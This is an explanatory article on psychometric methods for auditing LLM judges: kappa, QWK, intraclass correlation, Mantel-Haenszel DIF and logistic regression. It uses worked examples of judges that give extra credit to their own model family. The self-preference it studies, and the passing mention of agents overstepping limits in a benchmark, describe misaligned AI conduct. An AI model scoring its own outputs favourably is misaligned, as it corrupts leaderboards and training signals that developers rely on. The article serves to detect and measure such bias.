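# Psychometric methods for detecting when a language-model judge rewards surface features it shares with the text it scores

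## What does it mean for a judge to reward features it shares with a text?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares pieces of writing, most often the output of other language models. Researchers and developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and open-ended answers are hard to grade by machine in any other way. A short program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but there is no key for a travel essay or a piece of medical advice. An LLM judge also produces text of its own, with typical wording, length and layout. Some of the texts it scores share these features, perhaps because the same model or a closely related one wrote them. If the judge gives those texts higher scores because of the shared features, its scores no longer measure only quality. Educational and psychological testing has long dealt with a similar problem,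 in which examiners and test questions favour one group for reasons unrelated to ability, and researchers now apply statistical tools from that field to LLM judges.

### What a judge does, and who uses the scores

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and described three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and assigns a number. Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to the prompt, which helps with mathematics problems that the judge might otherwise get wrong. A grading prompt can be very short. The sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge give some reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity".

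Many evaluators now also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes this as a way to break one overall impression into finer criteria that people can interpret. For example, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had judges read eight answers to the same clinical question, score each from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then rank all eight.

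Judges' scores inform different kinds of decisions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links pairwise judging to the collection of preference data, and single scores to uses that need an absolute mark, such as rubric-based grading, feedback to students and reward modelling, where the scores are used to train another model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds leaderboards and routine quality control. Half a point of undeserved credit can swap the ranks of two adjacent models on a leaderboard, and in training it can compound because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

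### The construct, and what does not belong to it

Testing specialists use the word construct for the quality they want a score to measure, such as correctness or helpfulness, which nobody can observe directly. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes evaluation with LLMs as the measurement of a latent property, which raters probe with the items of an instrument. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) compares LLM judging to an ordinary exam, with the response as the examinee, the rubric as the test, and the judge as the marker.

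*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) distinguishes two ways a score can miss its construct. An assessment can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. It can also be too broad and pick up construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences between scores that come reliably from something other than the construct. For example, a judge that adds half a point for bullet points adds it every time, so averaging over more responses will not remove this error as it would a random one.

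Construct-irrelevant variance can lower or raise scores. Difficult reading passages in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of weak readers who know the subject. A musician gets an invalidly high mark for sight-reading if they have already practised the piece. The extra credit an LLM judge gives to text that resembles its own is similar to the musician's case, except that the familiarity is the scorer's, and the writer of the response may have done nothing to earn the credit.

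A surface feature is a property of wording, length or layout that can change while the substance of a response stays the same. Surface features can still be relevant to quality. Numbered steps and clear headings help a beginner follow a tutorial, so a judge that scores usefulness to beginners should give credit for them, even if it formats its own tutorials the same way. The same headings don't make a two-sentence answer to a factual question more correct, so credit for them in a correctness score is construct-irrelevant, whether or not the judge tends to use headings itself.

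In Messick's own example, an examiner might treat skill in communicating mathematical ideas as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers' content standards counted it as part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to LLM judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They call an edit construct-preserving if it leaves the correct verdict on a given criterion unchanged, and construct-changing if it alters that verdict. Making a text's register more uniform preserves the construct when the criterion is whether a scientific claim fits its evidence, but changes it when the criterion is tone. An edit's size doesn't show which kind it is, since a two-word edit that turns "some" into "all" can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it unchanged.

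An evaluator has to state the criterion before anyone can call credit for a feature a bias, but many prompts ask only for "overall quality" or "helpfulness". Length is hard to classify because a longer answer may be more complete or just longer. A judge can also give too much credit for a feature that belongs to the construct. If clear headings make a tutorial slightly more useful and the judge adds two points for them, most of that increase is construct-irrelevant variance.

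### Three reasons for a high score

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared six models' win rates under different LLM judges with their win rates under human judges. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues called the suspected effect "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They left open whether they had found it because they had little data, the differences were small, and they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

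Their caution was reasonable, because a judge may give its own output a high score for different reasons. The output may be better than the alternatives, the judge may give everyone high scores, or it may give extra credit to this particular source (the system or person that wrote the response). Yang and colleagues similarly note that when a judge picks its own answer over another model's, the choice alone doesn't show whether the answer was better, the judge was biased, or both.

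An additive equation keeps the possibilities apart. For judge *j* and source *s*,

    score(j, s) = μ + Q(s) + L(j) + G(j, s) + error

Here μ is the average score over all judges and sources. Q(s) is the source's quality, or how far its responses score above or below that average regardless of the judge. L(j) is the judge's leniency, or how far its scores lie above or below the average regardless of what it reads. Researchers who use rater models usually reverse the sign and call this term severity. G(j, s) is the judge-by-source interaction, or how far this judge's scores for this source differ from what the source's quality and the judge's leniency together predict, and it is the only term that represents the bias in question. The error term covers chance variation from one response or scoring run to the next. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) write a judge's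 support for a candidate in the same form, with every effect defined as a deviation from an average.

In this example, models A and B answer the same questions, and each then scores both sets of answers from 1 to 10. The table illustrates the difference with invented average scores for two cases.

| Case | Judge | Responses by A | Responses by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | B | 7.0 | 6.0 |
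| 2 | A | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | B | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Judge A's scores are the same in both cases. It gives its own responses one point more than B's, so someone who looked only at judge A would suspect favouritism in both cases or in neither. But in case 1, judge B also scores A's responses one point higher. The sources differ by one point and the judges differ by one point in leniency. These two differences account for all four scores, so the interaction is zero.

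In case 2, judge B reverses the order. Both sources average 7.0 across the two judges, so the quality term is zero for each. Judge A averages 7.5 and judge B 6.5, so their leniency terms are +0.5 and −0.5. For judge A's own responses, the equation predicts 7.0 + 0 + 0.5 = 7.5, but the score is 8.0, so the interaction is +0.5. The same calculation for judge B's own responses also gives +0.5.

Even case 2 does not show which judge is biased. Judge A prefers its own responses by one point and judge B prefers its own by one point, a disagreement of two points. A's responses may be one point worse than B's, with judge A adding two points to its own. They may be one point better, with judge B adding two points to its own. Or the responses may be equally good, with each judge adding one point to its own. All three explanations produce the same table, and the even split into +0.5 and +0.5 comes from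 the convention that effects are deviations from an average. To choose among the explanations, an auditor needs more information, such as scores from a third judge unconnected to either model, or a reference score, meaning an outside measure of quality from humans or a correctness check.

Differences in quality can also hide a real bias. Suppose A's responses are one point worse than B's, and judge A adds one point to its own. Its average scores for the two sources are then equal, and it looks impartial. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with simulated scores. When the judge's extra credit is fixed and only the quality of its own writing varies, the visible gap shrinks or grows. One point of real quality may also move one judge's score by a full point and another's by less, so the paper drops the simple equation's assumption of a common scale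 and gives each judge its own slope.

The judging format affects which terms can appear. A judge that must choose between two answers cannot favour both, so the leniency term drops out in the balanced pairwise design of Awuni and colleagues, but the quality term remains. A judge from a strong family of models will therefore seem to favour that family merely because its models win often, and a judge from a weak family will seem fair. Ansari and colleagues make the same objection to measuring how often a judge ranks its own answer above its competitors. If several judges instead assess the same response, its quality is the same for all of them and cancels when their judgments are compared. Most estimators of the interaction start from this comparison.

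### Self, family and style

Three names for the extra credit are in circulation, and they do not mean quite the same thing.

Self-preference occurs when a judge scores its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define it as a model rating its own text above text by others when human annotators consider them equally good. They use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote and scored the text, possibly under very different prompts. They do not claim that the model has any notion of itself, and they point out that it could prefer its own text without being able to recognise it.

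Family preference is the same extra credit for output from other models of the judge's developer or model line. It needs its own name because an audit that never has a judge score its own output rules out self-preference but can still contain family preference. Awuni and colleagues use this design, so any same-family effect they measure must be family preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate both effects in one equation and leave out the family term for a judge's own responses to avoid counting the same credit twice.

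A preference for a shared style depends on the text itself, whereas self-preference and family preference are defined by who wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposes that judges prefer familiar text, meaning text that is more predictable to the model, regardless of who wrote it. If so, a person who wrote like the judge would get the same increase in score. This is one possible explanation for self-preference, since a model's own output usually contains many of its stylistic habits.

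Judges' responses to formatting can produce a judge-by-source interaction even when neither judge has any information about who wrote what. Suppose model A puts headings in 80% of its responses and model B in 30%. As a judge, A adds 0.6 points for headings and B adds 0.1, on a criterion to which headings are irrelevant. Judge A's bonus then adds an average of 0.48 points to A's responses and 0.18 to B's, a gap of 0.30. Judge B's bonus adds 0.08 and 0.03, a gap of 0.05. The difference between the two gaps, 0.25 points, is a judge-by-source interaction. If judge B also added 0.6 points for headings, the interaction would disappear, but both judges would still be rewarding an irrelevant feature. The equation would attribute A's 0.30-point advantage to quality because the two judges agree on it.

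Barring a model from scoring its own output removes self-preference, and barring its whole family removes family preference too, but neither rule is sure to remove credit for a style that judges from several developers share. An auditor can't easily control for style either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that a response's style and quality are mixed together in generated text. The same obstacle stopped Zheng and colleagues in 2023.

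Psychometrics offers three families of methods. An agreement statistic measures how closely different raters' scores for the same responses agree. An analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) checks whether responses that are equal on the construct but come from different sources get different scores on one item, such as a single line of a rubric. A test of measurement invariance checks whether the rubric's criteria relate to quality in the same way for every source, so that equal quality yields equal expected scores. Chen and colleagues use "invariance" more loosely, to mean that a verdict does not change when an edit preserves the construct.

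## What does agreement between raters show, and what does it hide?

Evaluators usually check an LLM judge by having people score some of the same responses and calculating how closely the two sets of scores match. A high agreement coefficient is good evidence that the judge's scores follow the human ones across the sample, but weak evidence that the judge is free of favouritism, because the usual coefficients add up disagreements while ignoring which model wrote each response. A judge can make many of its errors in favour of its own model family and still get a coefficient that most researchers would accept.

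### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is rare. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which only 10 of 100 responses meet a criterion. A judge that marks every response as failing still agrees with the humans on 90 of them.

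Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

    κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement to expect if the raters gave their verdicts independently of each other, each at their own pass rate. If the humans pass a share *h* of the responses and the judge passes a share *j*, then

    P_e = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For the judge that fails everything, *h* is 0.1 and *j* is 0, so P_e is 0.9 and kappa is 0. A judge that passes 5 of the 10 good responses and fails all the others has an agreement of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.64.

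The correction causes a problem when almost all responses get the same verdict. P_e is then close to 1, and a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or below, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file reading. On two kinds of violation that agents rarely committed, its kappas were −0.01 and −0.02, even though raw agreement was high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on the extraction of legal reasoning from court rulings, found the same paradox where nearly all ratings fell into one category.

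The paradox matters when comparing kappas between sources, because kappa can differ even when the judge treats the sources alike. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of good responses and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones, whichever source wrote them. Its kappa is 0.80 for a source whose responses are good half the time, and 0.43 for a source whose responses are good 95% of the time.

### How a high kappa can conceal a favoured family

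In this invented example, humans and a judge each pass or fail 1,000 responses, 100 of them from the judge's own model family. The humans pass half of those 100 and half of the other 900, and we assume for now that they are right.

| Source | Both pass | False fails | False passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources (900) | 405 | 45 | 45 | 405 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
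| Own family (100) | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All (1,000) | 455 | 45 | 65 | 435 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The judge passes 52% of all responses and the humans pass 50%, so P_e is 0.50 and kappa is (0.89 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.78. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) classed judges as human-like if their average kappa with human annotators was within one standard deviation of the humans' own average. The judges that met this criterion had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816, so the judge in the example falls just below their range. Yet it passes 70% of its own family's responses, 20 percentage points more than the humans do.

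Kappa doesn't reflect the direction of errors either. Suppose the judge had instead failed 20 of its family's 50 good responses and passed none of the bad ones. It would be harsh towards its own family, with a pass rate of 30%, but overall agreement would still be 0.89 and kappa 0.78. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this holds for all symmetric coefficients, meaning those that stay the same when false passes and false fails are swapped.

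Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that many report several coefficients at once. This adds little on pass/fail data, where Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal. Kappa does add information, because it falls below phi when the judge's pass rate differs from the humans'. In the example, phi and kappa are both 0.78 for the whole sample, since the pass rates are only two points apart. Within the judge's own family, phi is 0.65 and kappa is 0.60.

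Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that researchers publish the confusion matrix (the four counts in each row of the table) next to any coefficient, and state how they handled ties and abstentions. To find favouritism, an auditor needs a separate matrix for each source, because the bottom row alone, with 65 false passes and 45 false fails, looks like slight general leniency.

### Graded scores and more than two raters

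Plain kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale like one between 1 and 5. Quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 minus the average squared difference between the raters' scores, divided by the average squared difference to expect if they scored independently. Some algebra turns this into

    QWK = 2 × cov(h, j) / [var(h) + var(j) + (mean(h) − mean(j))²]

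where *h* and *j* are now the human and judge scores, var is the variance, and cov is the covariance (the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations). QWK therefore falls if the judge orders responses differently from the humans, spreads its scores more widely or narrowly, or scores higher or lower on average. A single number can't show which of these happened.

For example, suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, equal means and a correlation of 0.80. QWK is then 0.80. Suppose the judge then adds a full point to every response from its own family. These responses make up 10% of the sample and are no better or worse than the rest. The judge's variance rises to 1.09 and its mean by 0.1, so QWK falls to 1.6 / (1 + 1.09 + 0.01) = 0.76. A judge that scored every response about 0.3 points too low would have the same QWK without favouring any family.

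Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, works with any number of raters and several types of scale. On pass/fail data, it is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa, another coefficient for several raters. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate a difference of about 0.001 for three judges and 100 responses. Like the other coefficients, alpha does not show which rater disagreed or about whose text. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used alpha to compare three LLM judges on 200 responses per metric, 120 of which came from the judge models. On one metric, alpha was only 0.42. The judges' rank correlations were similarly low, so they disagreed about which responses were better as well as how strictly to score them. But a single alpha combines each judge's scores for its own output with its scores for the other responses.

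The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses. Its absolute-agreement form counts differences in severity as error by including differences in the raters' average scores in the total variance, while its consistency form leaves them out. A very strict judge and a very lenient one can therefore have a consistency coefficient of 1 if their scores differ by the same amount on every response. Both forms combine any extra credit a judge gives to one source's responses with the rest of the unexplained disagreement.

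Researchers also use alpha to compare repeated runs of one judge, where a high value means even less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose repeated verdicts had an alpha above 0.95 but depended heavily on the order of the answers. A judge that adds a point to its own family's responses on every run would also be consistent.

### Twelve judges with similar correlations and very different severity

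*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), an audit of language-model judges, shows how much a correlation can leave out. Sunkavalli collected scores from 12 Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen models on 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection released for a 2012 scoring competition. Each model scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before it could score the English essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

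Severity here is the average difference between a judge's scores and the human scores. On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the humans on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of .53, although their average scores were 149 points apart.

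Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with the human scores was between .18 and .38. A rater's severity affects QWK, but an evaluator can't determine severity from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a QWK of .36, but Sonnet's scores averaged 56 points below the human scores and Opus's averaged 127 points below.

Trained human raters also differ in severity, but much less than the judges do. Two trained people scored each ASAP essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. The gap between the highest and lowest of 11 averages tends to be wider than the gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times that of the trained pair.

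The ENEM human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, with no information about the individual raters. This makes it uncertain how far any judge is from a proper human standard, but does not affect the distance between judges. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of .89) but changed considerably in English (.56).

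Differences in severity matter most when a score has an absolute meaning. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample would have passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Severity seemed to matter less for choosing between judges. A pre-registered test found no reliable case in which correcting for severity reversed the order of two judges on a QWK leaderboard, though it could have detected only fairly large reversals.

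The intraclass correlation in the audit depends on whether it counts differences in judge severity. The estimated variance is 14,552 for differences between essays, including their prompts, 4,048 for differences in judge severity, and 5,593 for everything else. With severity included, the absolute-agreement coefficient for a single score is 14,552 / 24,193 = 0.60. Leaving severity out gives a consistency coefficient of 14,552 / 20,145 = 0.72.

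These results measure each judge's severity, not whether it favours a source. Students wrote all the essays, so no judge could favour its own output or that of its model family. The audit therefore estimates the leniency term L(j) in the additive equation but not the interaction G(j, s). The judges also disagreed about individual essays beyond their differences in general strictness, with a variance of 3,471. In a sample with several sources, that variance would include favouritism along with every other reason for judges to disagree about a text.

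Judges whose pass/fail verdicts are usually correct can still differ in the kind of errors they make. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 10 models as judges of 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answers in the prompt. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their errors that were false passes differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, so a judge with many false passes may have been lenient in general or only towards that model's answers.

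### What agreement between related models can reveal

Some evaluators without human scores check whether several LLM judges agree. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) notes that such a check can expose differences between judges but not a bias they all share. Zhu similarly warns that Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency across test items, can rise when a judge's errors occur in clusters.

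Excess agreement can itself be useful evidence, though. If two models make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts, an auditor can use this as a measure of their similarity and check whether a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did so. They started from error consistency, a measure that an earlier group had developed to compare image classifiers with people. It has the same form as kappa, but its observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. For models with accuracies *a₁* and *a₂*, the expected agreement is

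    c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

Two models with 90% accuracy would agree in this sense on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so Goel and colleagues developed CAPA to replace it on multiple-choice questions. To calculate observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each answer option, add up the products, and average over all questions. For expected agreement, they assume that each model gives the correct option its usual average probability and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. The final step is the same as for kappa. A positive value means that the models agree more than you would expect from their accuracies alone.

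They then had nine judges assess 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The similarity and accuracy figures came from the multiple-choice answers. The judges marked the free-text answers as correct or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

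Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. Part of this correlation could arise because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the scored model, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. The association also held for models outside the judge's own family.

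A judge-by-source interaction can come from the substance of the answers as well as from a preference for surface features. Without an answer key, a judge that would make the same error as the model it is marking will probably accept the wrong answer, however the model phrases it. Repeating the experiment with an answer key would help separate the two explanations, since shared errors should then matter much less, while a preference for a familiar style could remain.

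### Comparing human and machine scores by group

Testing organisations faced a similar problem when they began to score essays by computer. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines for high-stakes tests. As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) summarise them in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, three thresholds became common:

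- QWK or the correlation between human and machine scores should be at least .70, so that the machine scores account for roughly half the variance.
- Human–machine agreement should be less than .10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The standardised mean difference, meaning the gap between the machine's and the humans' average scores divided by a standard deviation, should be less than .15.

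The judge that favours its own family easily meets two of these criteria, and checking the remaining one would need a second set of human verdicts. QWK equals kappa on pass/fail data, so the judge's QWK is 0.78. Its overall pass rate is 0.02 above the humans', and the standard deviation of the human verdicts is 0.5, so the standardised difference is 0.04. On its own family's outputs alone, the standardised difference is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.40, far above the limit.

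The thresholds can miss a serious problem even on a whole sample. Casabianca and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS mention an item with a QWK of .86 and a standardised difference of .01. A response's human true score is the average it would get from many human raters. The machine scores predicted this true score with only 25% less error than giving every response the same average score.

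Williamson, Xi and Breyer also wanted evidence about the effects on subgroups of test-takers. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared the scores by gender, ethnicity and country. ETS later examined the pre-2012 GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. For some demographic groups, the average scores from e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program, differed notably from the human averages. The differences did little harm because e-rater was used only to check the human score, with a threshold for how far the two could diverge, a safeguard that most LLM judges lack. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, made a similar comparison for a language model that had already done well on QWK, the standardised difference and exact agreement.

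An audit for favouritism can use the same method to compare sources, such as language models and human writers, instead of demographic groups. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, cite a 2025 study by Bevilacqua and colleagues, who reported that LLM essay scorers tend to rate GPT-generated text above human writing. To tell bias from a real difference in quality, an auditor would need human scores for both kinds of essay, to check whether generated text has a larger advantage in the LLM's scores than in the human ones.

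Human scores are an imperfect standard for detecting bias in a language-model judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* deals with responses that have more than one defensible rating, and people and LLMs may choose differently among those ratings. If one source produces more of these responses, the gap between human and LLM scores for that source may partly reflect those choices.

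A gap can also appear when a judge treats every source the same. The judge in the earlier example wrongly fails 10% of good responses and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. If 80% of a source's responses are good, the judge passes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of them, six points too few. If only 20% are good, it passes 26%, six points too many. It seems to favour the weaker source, but its error rates are the same for both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* offers a correction for this kind of distortion, using human-labelled responses to estimate the judge's error rates.

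Graded scores can have the same problem if a judge avoids the ends of the scale. Sunkavalli tested for this on the ASAP essays by grouping them by one human's scores and comparing the judges with the other human. On two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges were relatively generous to weak essays and strict with strong ones. One set showed no such pattern, and the remaining set showed the reverse. An auditor therefore can't assume the same correction will work for every task.

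With pass/fail verdicts, it helps to compare the judge's error rates on good and bad responses separately. In the invented example, the judge wrongly passed 20 of the 50 bad responses from its own model family (40%), but only 45 of the 450 from other sources (10%). A difference in the number of good responses can't explain this gap, because both rates cover only responses that humans failed.

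## How does differential item functioning compare responses of equal quality?

The basic step in differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is to compare sources separately among good and bad responses. Testing specialists developed the method to find exam questions that are unfair to one group of people.

### From exam questions to rubric criteria

Suppose 62% of the men and 48% of the women taking a mathematics test answer a question correctly. The question may be unfair, perhaps because it assumes knowledge of a sport that more of the men follow. But the men in this sample may also know more mathematics. Testing specialists call the raw 14-point gap "impact" and reserve "DIF" for a gap that remains between men and women of equal ability. Dorans and Holland (1992) explain this distinction in *DIF Detection and Description* as the need to "compare the comparable".

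The raw gap between two groups on a question can overstate or understate DIF. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, compares 755 female and 745 male students on a 31-question mathematics test. The male students did 7.6 percentage points better on question 8, but the difference was negligible among students with similar total scores. On question 12, the female students were only 3.1 points ahead, yet matching by total score showed moderate DIF in their favour. The male students had slightly higher total scores, so they should have been a little ahead on a neutral question.

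The method carries over to LLM judges if we replace each part of the exam with its counterpart:

| Exam | LLM judging |
|---|---|
| Test-taker | Response |
| Question (item) | Rubric criterion |
| Right or wrong answer | Judge's pass or fail verdict |
| Group, such as women and men | Source, such as the judge's own family and all others |
| Ability | Quality |
| Matching variable, usually the total test score | Reference score |

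Multiple-choice tests use a fixed answer key, so scoring them doesn't involve a marker's judgement. An LLM judge's verdict depends on both the wording of the criterion and how the judge applies it, and a DIF analysis of a single judge doesn't separate the two.

Matching responses on the judge's own total score can also hide bias. If a judge favours its own family equally on every criterion, it raises the family's totals too, and the matched comparison shows no difference. Exam analysts face a milder form of this problem. They can drop suspicious questions from the total and match again, and *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that this improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction. But if every question is biased against the same group, no unbiased questions remain to match on. An auditor therefore needs a reference score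 from outside the judge, and any errors in that score carry over into the result.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to exam questions a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel had published in 1959 for medical research. The auditor sorts responses into strata by reference score, counts passes and fails for each group within every stratum, and then combines the strata into one estimate. In this invented example, a judge marks 400 responses on one criterion:

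| Quality stratum | Source | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Own family | 30 | 70 |
| Low | Others | 20 | 80 |
| High | Own family | 80 | 20 |
| High | Others | 70 | 30 |

The procedure compares odds, meaning passes divided by fails. For stratum *k*, let *a* and *b* be the own family's passes and fails, *c* and *d* the other sources' passes and fails, and *n* the total number of responses. The common odds ratio is

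    α = Σ(a_k × d_k / n_k) / Σ(b_k × c_k / n_k)

With the numbers in the table, this gives

    α = (30 × 80/200 + 80 × 30/200) / (70 × 20/200 + 20 × 70/200) = 24 / 14 = 1.71

The odds of a pass are 1.71 times as high for responses from the judge's own family as for responses of similar quality from other sources. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. If the source made no difference, we would expect 100 of the family's 200 responses to pass, 25 in the low stratum and 75 in the high one, but 110 did. The Mantel-Haenszel significance test puts the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance at about 3%.

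ETS converts the odds ratio into an index on the scale it uses for the difficulty of exam questions:

    index = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × ln(1.714) = −1.27

The sign depends on which group is which. Analysts call the group that may be at a disadvantage the focal group, here the other sources, and the comparison group the reference group, here the judge's own family. (The reference group has no connection with the reference score.) A negative index means that the criterion is harder for the focal group to pass. ETS then sorts the results into three classes:

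- **A, negligible:** the index is smaller than 1 in size, or does not differ significantly from zero.
- **B, moderate:** the result belongs in neither A nor C.
- **C, large:** the index is at least 1.5 in size and significantly larger than 1.

An index with an absolute value of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53 (or its inverse, 0.65), and an absolute value of 1.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.89 (or 0.53). The example is therefore a B effect against the other sources.

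A criterion can be in class A because it has no DIF or because there is too little data. With half as many responses in every cell of the example, the odds ratio would still be 1.71, but the significance test would give a probability of about 14%, and the criterion would move to class A. Zwick found that the rule for class C also often misses DIF, even in large samples.

The classes were also designed for exams, where one slightly unfair question among 40 has little effect on the total and may be offset by another that favours the opposite group. A judge that favours its own family on one criterion may well favour it on the others, so that the effects add up. An auditor should therefore look at the direction of all the indices together, including those in class A.

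Many rubrics use marks from 0 to 5 instead of pass and fail. Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997), in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, evaluated statistics for this case, including the standardised mean difference. To calculate it, the auditor subtracts the reference group's average mark from the focal group's in each stratum, then averages these differences, weighting each stratum by its share of the focal group. For example, suppose responses from other sources (the focal group) average 0.4 points less than those from the judge's family among weak responses and 0.2 less among strong ones. If 60% of the focal group's responses are weak, the result is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.32 points. Essay scoring uses the same name for a different statistic.

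### When the bonus depends on quality

In the example, the odds ratio is 1.71 in both strata. Testing specialists call this uniform DIF, because the odds ratio is the same at every level of the matching variable. The advantage in percentage points can still vary. An odds ratio of 1.71 raises a pass rate of 50% to 63%, but one of 95% only to 97%.

In non-uniform DIF, the odds ratio itself changes with quality. A judge might overlook faults in its family's weak answers but treat strong answers alike. Logistic regression can detect this. For each criterion, the auditor fits

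    ln[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × quality + β₂ × own + β₃ × quality × own

P is the probability that the judge passes the response, quality is the reference score, and own is 1 if the response comes from the judge's family and 0 otherwise. β₂ is the family's advantage at quality 0, and β₃ is the change in that advantage for each additional point of quality. As Briggs explains, the auditor fits three models: one with quality only, one that adds β₂, and one that also adds β₃. If adding β₂ makes the model fit significantly better, there is uniform DIF. If adding β₃ improves the fit further, the DIF is non-uniform.

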